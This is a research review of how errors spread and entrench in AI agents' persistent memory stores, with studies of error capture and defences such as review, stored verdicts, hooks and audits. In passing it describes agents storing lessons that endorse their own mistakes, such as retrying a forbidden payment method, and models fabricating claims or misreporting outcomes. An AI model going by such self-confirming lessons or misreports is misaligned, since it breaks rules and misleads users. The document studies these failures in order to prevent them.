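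Their product, $q\alpha\eta$, is the chance that one attempt to write a lesson produces a bad lesson from affected records and stores it. As an invented example, let $q = 0.5$, $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\eta = 0.9$. The product is 0.18, so in 50 attempts the agent would store about nine such lessons. Excluding affected records would make $q$ zero. A check that stopped half of the bad lessons now stored would lower $\eta$ to 0.45 and the expected number to 4.5.

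Earlier errors did not necessarily cause these nine lessons. If the agent would also write a bad lesson 40% of the time from unaffected records, its old lessons made no difference. To show that old errors produce new ones, $\alpha$ has to be higher than the rate for unaffected records, and the two sets of records have to be otherwise comparable. The product also describes only one attempt to write a lesson, so it can't by itself predict whether errors will take over a store in the long run.

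### Evidence for each step

There is good evidence that a bad lesson changes what an agent does. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) describes a shopping agent whose memory contained eight procedures. The eighth was to keep turning pages until a suitable item appeared, with no definition of "suitable" and no rule for when to stop. The agent turned pages 2.3 times as often with this procedure in its memory as without it. The result comes from a single run of 50 shopping tasks in each condition.

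Wang and colleagues also tested the effect of incorrect lessons, using 30 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and computer apps. For each topic, GPT-5.5 wrote one lesson with a correct procedure and one with an incorrect procedure. A Qwen model completed 23% of the tasks without lessons, 40% with the correct ones and 20% with the incorrect ones. It completed only about one fewer task with incorrect lessons than with none, so in this test, lacking correct lessons hurt performance more than following incorrect ones.

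The evidence that bad lessons produce further bad lessons is weaker. To look for it, Wang and colleagues recorded which lessons were in the context that produced each new one. They flagged a lesson as bad if the agent's success rate was at least five percentage points lower on test tasks where it retrieved the lesson than on tasks where it didn't. A lesson needed at least three retrievals to count.

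In most of the six settings examined, lessons with at least one flagged parent were more likely to be flagged than lessons with none. The largest gap was 55 percentage points, for the model Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld's household tasks.

Wang and colleagues are clear that this association doesn't establish cause. Difficult tasks could explain it, because a sound lesson about a difficult kind of task will often come up when the agent is about to fail, so this method may flag it as bad. New lessons from those attempts will probably concern the same kind of task and get flagged for the same reason. The audit also didn't check whether a new lesson contained the same error as its parent. Wang and colleagues don't report how many lessons were in each group, and they hadn't checked the totals against the detailed logs.

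### Throwing lessons away after use

Wang and colleagues propose a design called Anti-Persistence, which stores records of past attempts and their outcomes but not lessons drawn from them. For each new task, the harness retrieves up to five similar attempts. It can show these to the agent directly or have a model turn them into advice for the task. The advice may describe actions that worked, set out a broader plan, or warn against mistakes made in failed attempts. After the task, the harness discards the advice and adds the new attempt to its records.

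To choose among these four options, the harness looks at how each has done on similar tasks. It picks the option $\mu$ with the highest score:

$$\hat{r}(\mu) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{n_\mu}}$$

The first term is the option's average result so far, weighted towards recent and closely related tasks, minus a small penalty for each extra model call. The second is a bonus for options the harness has tried less often, where $N$ is the number of past tasks counted, $n_\mu$ is how many of them used this option, and $c$ sets the size of the bonus. In an example that Wang and colleagues constructed, warnings had an average result of 0.65 and had been used in two of ten past tasks. With $c = 0.5$, the bonus was 0.54, and the total of 1.19 beat the other three options. The bonus can lead the harness to retry an option after a poor start, which also counteracts the hot stove effect.

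The researchers tested the design with three models on household tasks, online shopping and ScienceWorld's science experiments. In each of the nine combinations, the agent did ten rounds of 50 practice tasks, and then they froze its memory and gave it tasks it hadn't practiced on.

| What stays in the store | Average success | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| Records only, with temporary advice (Anti-Persistence) | 59.9% | 9.3 |
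| Records only | 53.5% | 9.5 |
| Records and lessons | 49.3% | 9.5 |
| Lessons only | 49.0% | 10.2 |

Stored lessons still helped compared with having no memory at all, which averaged about 41%. But adding lessons to the records lowered the average by about four points. AutoRefine, a method that regularly deletes the lessons with the worst results, averaged about 47%. Deletion may have left in place later lessons derived from the bad ones, which could explain the poor result. But AutoRefine also writes and retrieves lessons differently, so the comparison doesn't show the cause.

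Anti-Persistence performed best in seven of the nine combinations. With the model Gemma, Reflexion did slightly better on household tasks, and keeping both records and lessons did slightly better on the science experiments.

In the most direct comparison, the harness either discarded the advice after use or stored it for later tasks, and nothing else differed.

| Model and test | No memory | Advice stored | Advice discarded |
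|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household tasks | 29.3% | 26.7% | 54.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, shopping | 33.3% | 34.0% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household tasks | 70.4% | 92.7% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 36.0% | 47.3% | 54.0% |

Discarding the advice gave better results in all four cases, by 3.3 to 28 points. With stored advice, Llama did about as well as it did without a memory, so storing the advice canceled out its benefit. Qwen kept most of the benefit. Each figure averages three runs. Two models aren't enough to establish that weaker models lose more from storing advice, though Gemini 3 Flash-Lite also did worse with a store of its own in Pokémon Emerald.

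These results show that storing lessons can lower an agent's score, but they don't show that this happens because false lessons produce more false lessons. Repeatedly following one bad lesson can lower the score just as much. Stored lessons may also take up limited context that would otherwise hold records of similar tasks, so even true lessons could lower the score.

A smaller test points to one of these other explanations. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 review lessons for the shopping tasks and keep the good ones. With this review, the lessons-only agent's success rate rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when they permanently added the approved lessons to the Anti-Persistence agent, its success rate fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. The set of lessons was frozen, so the fall can't have come from stored lessons producing more of them. Wang and colleagues report only the overall rates for this test, so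 it is unclear how much the rates vary between runs.

Discarding advice doesn't completely stop errors from reinforcing themselves either. If the temporary advice is to search only the cabinets, the record of that task will still show a search of only the cabinets, and a model can draw the same advice from it before the next task. The agent can also copy the record directly, as Xiong and colleagues' agents seem to have done. Wang and colleagues' agents may have had more protection against this because their records included the benchmark's result for each attempt, and two of the three kinds of advice drew only on successes. But the search through seven cabinets in the cup example would count as a success.

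## When a store of notes cleans itself and when errors take it over

If an agent copies some of its old mistakes but also writes enough true notes, the mistakes become a smaller and smaller part of what it reads. Otherwise, they may fill its notes. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, a 2026 preprint by Wenhui Chen and three co-authors, examines when each outcome occurs, using a short equation and about 4,600 runs of a deliberately simple agent.

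The agent answers the same question 150 times. In most runs, the answer is a figure, such as the revenue of an invented company. The store starts with ten notes that answer the question, some with the true figure and the rest with a false one that differs by one digit. At each step, the software picks eight notes at random, the model reads them and answers, and the software adds the answer to the store as a new note. The software never deletes notes, and the prompt includes no warning that they might be wrong. A model repeating a false note it has read is about the simplest case of what Wang and colleagues call error reproduction.

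### How the share of false notes changes

Let $n$ be the number of notes in the store, $f$ the share of them that are false, and $k$ the number the agent reads at each step. The copy probability $\gamma(\varphi)$ is the chance that the agent writes a false answer when a fraction $\varphi$ of the notes it has just read are false. The researchers measured it by counting how often the agent's answer was false at each value of $\varphi$, for example across all the steps at which six of the eight notes it read were false.

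Because the software picks notes at random, $\varphi$ varies from step to step even if the store stays the same. Averaging the copy probability over all the possible draws gives $\gamma_{\text{eff}}(f)$, the chance that the next note will be false. The store now holds $fn$ false notes, and after one more step it will hold $fn + \gamma_{\text{eff}}(f)$ on average, out of $n+1$. The expected change in the false share is therefore

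$$\frac{fn+\gamma_{\text{eff}}(f)}{n+1}-f=\frac{\gamma_{\text{eff}}(f)-f}{n+1}$$

The preprint writes this drift equation with $n$ in place of $n+1$, which makes little difference in a large store.

Suppose 5 of an agent's 20 notes are false, a share of 25%. If the agent's next note has a 10% chance of being false, the expected share falls to 5.1/21, or 24.3%. If the chance is 40%, the expected share rises to 5.4/21, or 25.7%. The expected share falls whenever the chance that the next note is false is lower than the share of false notes already in the store. Self-cleaning here means that false notes become a smaller share of the total, although the old ones all remain.

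### Why the threshold is one in k

The equation gives a simple rule for errors that are still rare. If a store has 800 notes, one of them false, an agent that reads eight notes at a time will read the false one about once in 100 steps. In that time it adds 100 notes, so the store grows by an eighth. For false notes to keep their share, their number must also grow by an eighth on average, so the agent must copy the false note one in every eight times it reads it.

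In general, when false notes are rare, the chance of drawing one is about $kf$, and drawing two at once is unlikely enough to ignore. If the agent never writes a falsehood after reading only true notes, then

$$\gamma_{\text{eff}}(f)\approx kf\,\gamma(1/k)$$

This is greater than $f$ exactly when $\gamma(1/k) > 1/k$, where $\gamma(1/k)$ is the copy probability when one of the $k$ notes is false. With eight notes, a rare error spreads if the agent copies a lone false note more than 12.5% of the time. An agent that reads more notes at once has a lower threshold because it reads each false note more often.

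An agent that cleans a store with few errors can make a store with many errors worse. Suppose an agent reads three random notes and always copies the majority. It never copies a lone false note, so rare errors die out. But if 60% of the store is false, the three notes will have a false majority 64.8% of the time, and the false share will grow. If 40% is false, this will happen only 35.2% of the time, and the false share will shrink.

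Mathematicians have long modeled processes like this as draws from an urn. Pemantle's *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* describes the original version, Pólya's urn, which starts with one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same color, and repeats this forever. The share of red balls settles at a level determined by chance. The early draws matter most because each new ball changes the share more when the urn holds fewer balls. Economists call this lasting effect of early chance events "lock-in".

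In Pólya's urn, the chance of adding a red ball always equals the share of red balls, so on average the share neither rises nor falls. The majority-following agent instead copies the minority less often than its share and the majority more often. *Correlation function for generalized Pólya urns* (2015) explains that an S-shaped rule of this kind can have two stable end points, and that chance at the start decides which one the share reaches. *The two-nest ants process on triangle-series-parallel graphs* (2026) states a theorem that, under any smooth rule, the share settles at a stable value where the chance of adding a color equals its share. For the majority-following agent, those values are 0% and 100% false. The chance also equals the share at 50%, but that value is unstable because any small deviation from it grows.

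### Two outcomes and a ceiling

In the main experiment, nine of the ten starting notes were false. The researchers ran five open models, with 8 to 27 billion parameters, on 44 invented topics each. Of the 220 runs, 173 ended with more than half of the notes in the store false, which the preprint calls capture. Another 39 ended with at most 31% false, and only eight fell in between.

On average, 79% of the notes in a store were false at the end of a run, but only 18 of the 220 runs finished within ten percentage points of that figure, so the average does not describe a typical run.

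The preprint describes two runs of the model Gemma 3 in detail. In both, seven of the first eight notes it read were false. In one run, it answered with the true figure anyway, did so in 148 of 150 answers, and finished with 11 false notes out of 160. In the other, it gave the false figure and never wrote the true one, so it finished with 159 false notes out of 160.

No run could have ended higher than 159 out of 160, because the store never deletes its one original true note. More generally, suppose the store starts with $n_0$ notes, of which $F_0$ are false. If the agent then writes $W$ notes and someone adds $R$ verified ones, the highest possible false share is

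$$f_{\max}=\frac{F_0+W}{n_0+W+R}$$

With 20 verified notes, the ceiling falls from 159/160 (99.4%) to 159/180 (88.3%).

The surviving true note is of little use to the agent, because a random draw of eight notes from 160 includes it only 5% of the time, and then alongside seven notes that contradict it. When 90% of the notes in a large store are false, a draw of eight contains at least one true note 57% of the time. Four of the models were tested on such stores and answered 13–23% of questions correctly from a single draw. With eight separate draws per question, they gave the right answer at least once for 63–75% of questions. A store can therefore still contain the right information when the agent's score is low, but an agent that gets several different answers has to work out which one is correct.

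The copy probabilities explain why the runs separated so sharply. The last column comes from a simulation in which a simple program replaced the model and wrote falsehoods at the model's measured rates.

| Model | Copied with 1 of 8 false | With 6 of 8 | With 7 of 8 | Runs that ended in capture | Capture in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 3% | 10% | 93% | 68% | 61% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 1% | 59% | 86% | 70% | 80% |
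| Phi-4 | 5% | 52% | 91% | 73% | 81% |
| Ministral 8B | 3% | 71% | 86% | 82% | 84% |
| Qwen3 8B | too few cases | 88% | 90% | 100% | 100% |

All five models followed large false majorities, and four of them almost always rejected a lone false note. Qwen copied more readily, giving the false answer 42% of the time when only three of the eight notes were false. When the researchers simulated an agent that had a 30% chance of writing a falsehood whatever it had read, 113 of 300 runs ended with 35% to 50% of the notes false. The gap in the middle therefore depends on agents being more likely to copy a falsehood when more of the notes are false.

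The simulation in the table uses copy probabilities from the same runs it is meant to match. In a fairer test, the researchers measured these probabilities on half the topics and used them to predict capture on the other half. The predictions were off by 7–8 percentage points on average. Predictions based on only three topics had been off by 28 points.

The same threshold applies to a lone true note in a store that is almost entirely false. The note spreads only if the agent writes the truth more than one time in eight (12.5%) after reading it. Gemma did so 7% of the time, which is below the threshold. Granite and Ministral did so 14% of the time, just above it, but in a store of 160 notes such a small difference would take a very long time to have any effect.

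A run's outcome was usually clear early. In 12 of the first 15 runs, whether the false share had risen or fallen after two or three steps correctly predicted the final outcome. The researchers first thought this was because each note matters more in a small store. They withdrew that explanation because they calculated that a run could in principle still reach either extreme after more than 40 steps, and they have no other explanation.

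### Cleaning without knowing the truth

The models' ability to clean the store is puzzling, because they had no way of knowing the true figure. The companies were invented, and without notes the models never gave the right answer. Yet Gemma gave the true figure 90% of the time when six of the eight notes contained a wrong one.

A likely reason is that the models were more likely to write one of the two numbers because of something unrelated to truth, such as how its digits looked. Gemma could reach a mix of six false notes and two true ones only if it had already begun to write the true figure, so those cases come mostly from topics where it was more likely to write that figure. On other topics it may have been more likely to write the false one.

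Other results fit this explanation. In a version with 45 verified notes added early, all five models ended with mostly false notes on four of nine topics and mostly true notes on the other five. When only one of Gemma's ten starting notes was false, half of the 20 runs still ended in capture, although a model that copied a lone false note only 3% of the time should have diluted it. The 3% is an average from runs that had already escaped, and it probably doesn't hold on topics where the model prefers the false number. The preprint concludes that the choice of topic matters more than the choice of model, but it doesn't test why.

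Starting with more false notes didn't always lead to more capture. Capture was 50% when 10% of Gemma's starting notes were false, 70% at 30%, 75% at 50%, and 68% at 90%.

The researchers also tested two larger models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (released in September 2025) and GPT-4o (May 2024), with nine of the ten starting notes false. They expected capture in fewer than half the runs, but it happened in 34 of 40 (85%), including all 20 of Claude's. Both models are old by late 2026 standards, but a better model may not do better here. If seven of eight records agree on a company's revenue and there is no other evidence, it is reasonable to go with the seven.

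Models did much better when they could know the answer. Another experiment asked for the capitals of 36 real places, and the false notes named a different real capital. With nine of ten starting notes false, about 17% of 360 runs with Granite and Ministral ended in capture, compared with 76% of their 88 runs on invented topics. When all eight notes were false, models copied the falsehood 71% of the time for the places they knew least about and 41% of the time for those they knew best. On invented topics, they copied it essentially every time.

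A model's knowledge from training can therefore serve as an outside check on its notes, but not on notes about the agent's own run, such as "cleared Mt. Moon".

In the preprint's most impressive result, also from the questions about capitals, comparing the copy probability for a lone false note with the one-in-eight threshold correctly indicated whether the false share would rise or fall in 353 of 360 runs. However, these runs started with one false note in ten, and only about 5% ended in capture, so always guessing that the false share would fall would have been right most of the time. The researchers also measured the copy probability in the same run it was supposed to predict. The result supports the arithmetic behind the threshold, but it doesn't show that a developer could forecast what will happen to a new store.

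### Verifying early or late

The researchers then tried four ways of protecting the store. Adding verified notes helped most, though how much it helped depended heavily on when they added them.

Suppose a store starts with nine false notes out of ten. If someone adds 15 verified notes before the agent writes anything, the false share drops to 9/25, or 36%, and the agent will often read more true notes than false ones. If the agent first writes 150 false notes, the same 15 verified notes lower the false share only from 159/160 to 159/175, or 91%. Adding one verified note to a store of $n$ notes multiplies the false share by $n/(n+1)$, which cuts it by 9% when the store has ten notes and by 0.6% when it has 160.

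The table shows how often runs ended in capture, with 15 runs in each cell. Without any verified notes, 47% did.

| Verified notes added | All at the start | Spread evenly | All at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 27% | 40% |
| 15 | 20% | 33% | 40% |
| 45 | 7% | 20% | 47% |

Five verified notes at the start helped more than 45 at the end. The percentages are unreliable because each is based on only three topics, and capture without verification rose from 47% to 79% with 44 topics. But the schedules ranked in the same order in a larger test with 220 runs per schedule and between 45 and 120 verified notes.

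In this experiment, the researchers knew from the start which fact needed checking. An agent beginning a long task has to guess which of its early notes it will rely on later, so it may have to spread its checks over many facts.

### Filters and labels

Another protection was a filter that stored an answer only if it agreed with the majority of the notes the agent had just read. When one of the ten starting notes was false, the filter either helped or made no difference for each of the five models. When nine were false, it made all five worse because it accepted the falsehood and rejected the corrections. Every model's store ended about 99% false. Without the filter, the stores of three of these models had averaged between 73% and 93% false on a fresh set of topics.

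The filter in the experiment compared new answers only with the agent's earlier notes, so the result doesn't show that all consistency filters are harmful. A filter that compares a new note with its source can still accept a correction when the rest of the store is wrong. *ConsistencyGate* (2026), by Zhang and Li, proposes a filter that relies on agreement between repeated samples from the model. It also defines a store's contamination rate as the fraction of its notes that are false, which is the same as $f$, but judges each note against its source.

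Labeling each note with its origin didn't reliably help either. When most of the notes in a store were false, labeling reduced capture in only two of the five models. It made some models copy falsehoods much less often and others much more often. The label was little help in telling whether a note was true, because the agent's own answers were only as accurate as the notes they were based on.

The researchers then varied how well the labels matched the truth. All five models did best when the labels were accurate and worst when they were misleading. Random labels produced results closer to those with misleading labels than to those with accurate ones. A label such as "observed" or "inferred" is therefore worth adding only if the agent's observations are right more often than its inferences and the agent applies the labels correctly.

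The last protection was to replace one of the eight notes with the agent's previous answer. When one in ten starting notes was false, this helped or did no harm in four of five models, although the result varied between topics. When nine in ten were false, it made no difference for four models and made one worse. The previous answer came from the same notes, so it added no new evidence.

### When retrieval isn't random

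Most memory systems retrieve the notes whose text is most similar to the question. With one false starting note in ten, switching from random to similarity-based retrieval cut capture from 53% to 3%. With nine in ten, it raised capture from 93% to 100%.

Similarity-based retrieval didn't help the agent find the true number. The question contained no figure, so the software had almost no basis for ranking the true number above the false one. It kept returning the same notes, and in a preliminary check it returned the same eight on all 59 consecutive steps examined. The agent's new answers then had no effect on what it read next, which stopped the feedback loop but kept the agent reading whichever notes were retrieved first.

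Removing duplicates made a mostly true store much more vulnerable to capture. When the software returned only one note for each distinct answer, capture with one false starting note rose to 90%. The agent would have seen one true figure and one false figure, with no sign that nine notes had supported the true one. The software also filled the remaining places with unrelated notes, so removing duplicates may not explain the whole increase.

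These results mean that the $1/k$ threshold and the capture rates apply only to random retrieval. The researchers also planted the first false notes themselves, so the capture rates don't show how often an agent's own first mistake would take over its store. The work hasn't been peer reviewed, and the researchers don't plan to release their data and code until a journal or conference accepts the paper.

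### Stores that replace old notes

The ceiling also depends on the store never deleting anything. Du argues that a well-designed store should merge notes, resolve contradictions and sometimes delete entries. If the store can delete false notes, it can recover faster than by adding true ones. But it might also delete its last true note, and its share of false notes could then reach 100%.

Agents that overwrite their memory can lose feedback about failed actions and repeat them. *AMBER* (2026), which trains web agents to keep an append-only memory, found that when agents overwrote their memory, feedback about a failed action remained after two steps in only 26% of runs, and after five steps in fewer than 1%. These agents repeated a rejected action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 for agents that only added to their memory.

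A store that replaces its notes can settle at a steady error rate. *RoMeRL* (2026), by Yang, Chen and colleagues, describes a memory with a fixed set of slots. For example, one slot holds the most recent failed attempt, and another holds the failed attempt with the highest usefulness score. New attempts replace old ones, and the software adjusts each attempt's score according to how well the agent does when it retrieves that attempt. The agent scored an average of 75.3% across the benchmark tests with this memory and 67.2% without one. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* cites *RoMeRL*'s analysis of how many slots hold errors in the long run as the closest existing result to its own.

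A simplified example shows why replacement has this effect. Suppose that in each round a correct slot has probability $a$ of becoming false, and a false slot has probability $b$ of becoming correct. The error rate stops changing when the two flows balance:

$$a(1-f)=bf \quad\Rightarrow\quad f=\frac{a}{a+b}$$

If $a$ is 2% and $b$ is 8%, the store tends towards 20% false whether it starts at 0% or 90%. With the values swapped, it tends towards 80%, so the false share can settle at a high level. The example assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay constant. If an agent with many false slots is more likely to write more false notes, even a store that replaces its notes could stay mostly false for a long time.

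A store that keeps everything can also settle at a mix of right and wrong notes if the agent's copy probability is less extreme. The database agent that Asadolahi and colleagues studied got some queries wrong even with clean examples and some right even with bad ones, so its store couldn't stay entirely right or entirely wrong. The error level their analysis predicts matches the one they observed.

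These processes resemble model collapse, in which models get worse from training on text that earlier models wrote. But training changes a model's weights, while an agent's errors accumulate in its notes. Training also draws on a whole body of text, which averages out much of the chance variation that affects an agent reading eight notes at a time. And developers can include the same human-written text in every round of training, so they don't have to decide, as the agent does, when to use a limited number of checks.

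## What prevents or repairs false notes

The harness can often record a fact itself instead of asking the model what happened. In the locked-door example, it could have logged "tried to move east, position unchanged" before the model called the door a wall. Gemini's Pokémon harness did something similar by keeping the map.

Wu used this approach after finding the job that never ran because nobody had added it to the scheduler. A program now compares the list of jobs that should exist with the jobs the computer is set to run, so neither a person nor a model has to report that a job is installed. Wu let the program correct the schedule only after a week without discrepancies. A bug in the daily audit still added a duplicate entry to the schedule three times, and Wu's audits may now report problems but not fix them.

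Information from the environment can mislead too. Backups to an external drive failed for 60 days because the operating system denied access to the drive. The same restriction blocked the diagnostic tools, which returned nothing, and the system recorded the empty output as normal. Wu fixed the tools so that they record "access denied" separately from "empty". The agent in the locked-door example also needed to distinguish finding no exit from being unable to look.

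A program can record that a step failed, but it usually can't determine why. Giving the model a list of failed actions, or allowing it to conclude that nothing needs to change, reduces wrong lessons, but the model still has to diagnose the failure.

### Reviewing lessons before storing them

In *Beyond Self-Reflection*, Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026) study lessons that endorse the agent's own mistake, a problem they call the Self-Confirmation Trap. In their example, the rules forbid paying for reservation changes with travel certificates. An agent tries to pay this way, and the system rejects the payment. The agent decides that it did the steps in the wrong order, and stores advice to reorder them and try the forbidden payment again.

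Their method, Execute-Distill-Verify (EDV), has three steps:

1. **Execute.** Two agents running on different models each attempt the task twice, without seeing each other's work.
2. **Distill.** A third model compares the four trajectories with the task's rules and the environment's feedback. It proposes lessons and states when each one applies.
3. **Verify.** The first two models vote separately on each lesson, and the software stores it only if both approve.

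An agent that misread the payment rule may well misread it again when it reviews its own attempt. If a different model read the rule correctly, the disagreement between their trajectories gives the third model a reason to check the rule.

To test this, three people judged stored lessons from simulated customer-service tasks in retail, without knowing which method had produced them.

| How the lessons were written | Lessons that endorsed a mistake | Correctness (1–5) |
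|---|---|---|
| The agent reflects on one attempt | 22% | 3.5 |
| ReasoningBank, one attempt | 16% | 3.8 |
| ReasoningBank, four attempts by one model | 11% | 4.0 |
| EDV | 5% | 4.5 |

In a separate test of the voting step, 80 of every 100 proposed lessons were correct. Voting removed 18 of the 20 wrong lessons, but also about 14 of the 80 correct ones.

One reviewer in EDV approved 40% of the wrong lessons and the other approved 32%. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would approve 12.8% of the wrong lessons, and in fact both approved 12%. This is much better than Asadolahi and colleagues' result, where the checkers shared many of the agent's errors. EDV's reviewers may have done better because they could read the rules and the environment's feedback. But Zhu and colleagues don't give the number of lessons, and their percentages would fit as few as 25 wrong lessons, of which both reviewers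 approved three.

EDV also improved performance. On service tasks not used to build the store, an agent completed 85.1% with EDV's lessons, 81.1% with those from the four-attempt version of ReasoningBank, and 76.4% with no memory. On retail tasks the agents had already practiced, EDV scored 88.6%. Removing the vote lowered this to 87.1%, as did using the best single model for every role. These differences are small, and the comparisons don't include a measure of how much results vary between runs.

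Building EDV's store took 85% more tokens than simple reflection on one attempt, but only 13.5% more than the four-attempt version of ReasoningBank, and the agent then used 11% fewer tokens when solving tasks. The need to run the same task four times from the same starting point limits EDV more. This is easy in a benchmark, but an agent running a real shop can't repeat a day. The reviewers also only read the evidence and don't try out the lessons. Zhu and colleagues froze the store before testing, so the results don't show how well EDV would prevent errors from accumulating over months of use.

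### Keeping the reviewer's verdict

Once stored, a lesson that barely passed a yes-or-no filter looks the same as one that passed easily. *MemGuard* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) preserves the difference by storing the reviewer's verdict with each note. It is unrelated to the system of the same name by Ha and colleagues.

After each task, a model called the verifier reads the trajectory and gives four scores from 1 to 5. They cover whether the agent completed the task, whether the evidence supports the result, whether the actions were valid, and whether the lesson would apply elsewhere. In the simplest case, the software combines the scores $v_j$ into a reward:

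$$R = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4}\frac{v_j-1}{4}$$

When the model's software interface gives the probability of each possible score, MemGuard uses the expected score instead. In doubtful cases, the verifier rereads the trajectory, once for evidence behind the result and once for risks. A lesson becomes active only if $R$ is at least 0.70 and a separate confidence value is at least 0.60.

In an example from the paper, a web agent has to edit one user's entry in a table. It filters the table, edits the first row and gets a confirmation message. The verifier detects that the agent never checked whose row it was, and gives scores of 3, 3, 3 and 2. The reward is (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25)/4, or about 0.44, which is too low for the software to store "edit the first row" as advice. Instead, it provisionally stores a warning to check whose row it is first. An agent that relied only on the confirmation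 message might have saved a bad method.

The software stores each note with its reward, confidence, label and verification date. These affect how highly it ranks the note when the agent needs advice, which of two conflicting notes it keeps, and which notes it moves to an archive that the agent doesn't normally read.

The researchers tested MemGuard with four models on four benchmarks, which covered command-line work, software repairs and two kinds of web task. It did best in all 16 combinations, beating ReasoningBank by just over four points on average. When the same verifier was used only as a filter, it beat ReasoningBank by about 1.6 points. Wang, Dong and colleagues conclude from this that persistent verdicts matter more than one-time filtering. That holds for the average, but on the web benchmark WebArena, three of the four models got most of their improvement from the filter. MemGuard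 also merges duplicate notes and keeps warnings separate from advice, so the rest of its lead can't all be attributed to the verdicts.

In the longest test, the agent worked through 2,294 software problems in order with one store. MemGuard and ReasoningBank tied on the first fifth of the problems, but MemGuard was 5.9 points ahead on the last fifth. We would expect this gap if errors were building up in ReasoningBank's store, but it could also mean that MemGuard's store kept getting better. A run without memory might have helped distinguish these explanations, but the researchers didn't include one.

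Of 800 verifier verdicts inspected in the MemGuard study, 60 wrongly accepted a lesson and 64 wrongly rejected one. MemGuard's other rules kept 38 of the 60 bad lessons from becoming active. Of the 22 that became active, the agent retrieved 18 and acted on 12, and six were associated with a failed task.

When the researchers randomly changed 30% of the verdicts, the filter alone did worse than no memory in three of the eight tests, all with Qwen-3.5-Plus. On WebArena, the filter's success rate fell from 52.0% to 43.5%, below the 44.2% achieved without memory. MemGuard's fell from 58.4% to 52.1%. Random mistakes probably do less harm than the repeated, similar mistakes a biased verifier would make.

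With the same model, verifying and managing the notes used about 4,500 tokens per task, averaged over the four benchmarks. The agent needed fewer steps, so its total was still lower than ReasoningBank's, at 81,000 tokens compared with 84,000.

### Warnings and required checks

A harness can also warn the agent when the agent reads a note. MemGuard shows each piece of advice with a confidence level and the conditions under which it applies. It also tells the agent not to follow a note that contradicts what the agent currently sees. The study's comparisons don't isolate the effect of these instructions.

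Wu labels sources on a five-level credibility scale and has the model mark claims that connect different subjects as strongly or weakly supported. In one summary-writing job, the patterns of fabrication Wu targeted became 53–92% less common. Wu had also banned particular phrases, so the labels may not account for the whole drop. Some of the patterns were ways of wording a claim, such as an unjustified "therefore", which the model could have dropped while still making things up.

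Dates and labels had mixed results in the earlier experiments. A required check worked much better. In Nakayashiki's study, nearly all decisions matched the current facts when the software itself looked up the outdated record.

Requiring a check before every action would be slow, so a harness might require one only when a mistake would be expensive. If a note has probability $p$ of being false, acting on it wrongly would cost $L$, and a check costs $C$, the check is worthwhile when

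$$pL > C$$

Suppose a customer's stored address has a 5% chance of being out of date, and asking the customer costs the equivalent of $1. If a wrong delivery would cost $40, the expected loss is $2, so the agent should ask. If it would cost $10, the expected loss is 50 cents, so the agent can go ahead without asking. The calculation assumes that asking would reveal the mistake. For an action the agent can't undo, the potential loss may be so large that even a very reliable note needs checking. The difficult part is estimating the chance that a note is wrong, and a stored confidence value can help only if the verifier's confidence matches how often the verifier is right.

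Developers can already enforce such checks in Claude Code with hooks, which are scripts that run at fixed points. Claude treats its notes as context and might not follow them, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, but a hook runs whatever Claude decides, and some hooks can block an action. A team could use a hook to run the tests before every commit (a saved set of code changes), even if Claude has noted that the tests already passed.

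### Expiry and audits

Old notes can expire. Codex drops notes from the set it consolidates if no session has used them within a certain period, and ranks the rest by how often they have been used, according to OpenAI's *Memories* (2026), a description in the program's source code. Vaughan's *The Memory Architecture Playbook* (2026) gives the default period as 30 days.

Deleting notes that go unused removes clutter, but an agent may use a false note often. Claude relied on "cleared Mt. Moon" constantly, so that note would never have expired. A true note about recovering from a rare fault might expire before it was needed. Vaughan suggests letting important notes fade more slowly and never deleting the most important ones. That would protect the rarely used true note, but it would also make a false note permanent if the system classed it as one of the most important. Measuring a note's age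 from the last time something outside the notes confirmed it would stop frequent use from preserving false notes, but it would take more checks.

Scheduled audits can look for errors that expiry misses. Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents in the personal assistant and found that the earlier audits would not have fully prevented any of them, though they would have given a partial warning of two. In 12 cases, the audits missed the problem because nobody had thought to check for that kind of problem. After Wu added new checks, the audits could block at least half of a repeat in 13 cases.

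Most of these incidents were software faults, but the same limitation applies to notes. An audit can easily check whether a file mentioned in a note still exists, but someone first has to think of that check. Wu also found that fixing one instance of a fault often wasn't enough. Two days after Wu corrected a missing line in one script, an automated tool introduced the same mistake into eight others. None of the faults for which Wu set up an automatic search of the whole project had come back by the end of the study.

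Wu spends half an hour a week reading the assistant's messages as an ordinary user would, to find new kinds of error. These readings continued to find more than the automatic checks did. A model that reviews the previous day's messages also found real faults, including an invented claim, but it had two bugs, one of which made it report that a message had been cut short when it hadn't.

Codex users can follow a similar routine published by stark-ai-de, in which the agent compares Codex's memories with the project's current files and treats the files as more reliable. The agent must write a report and make a backup, and it may delete or change memories only after the user approves.

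### Deleting, restoring and starting again

Removing a false lesson changes how an agent behaves. Zhu and colleagues chose new retail tasks for which the agent retrieved a lesson that people had confirmed was wrong. They ran these tasks with the lesson left alone, removed or corrected, for a total of 60 runs in each condition.

| What happened to the false lesson | Agent repeated the mistake | Agent completed the task |
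|---|---|---|
| Left in place | 50% | 40% |
| Removed | 30% | 55% |
| Corrected | 20% | 65% |

The agent still made the same mistake in 30% of runs after the lesson was removed, so the lesson was only part of the cause. Correcting the lesson worked better than removing it, but a developer has to know the right answer to correct it, whereas removing it only requires knowing that it is wrong.

Removing a note may leave behind others that the agent derived from it. Codex partly addresses this. It keeps summaries of individual sessions and a merged memory file. When it removes a session summary, it shows a model what has changed, and the model updates the merged file. If the model fails to link a sentence to the deleted summary it came from, the sentence can stay. A log connecting each note to its sources would let the harness find such sentences without relying on the model's judgment. None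 of the studies discussed here tested whether deleting derived notes this way stops an error from returning.

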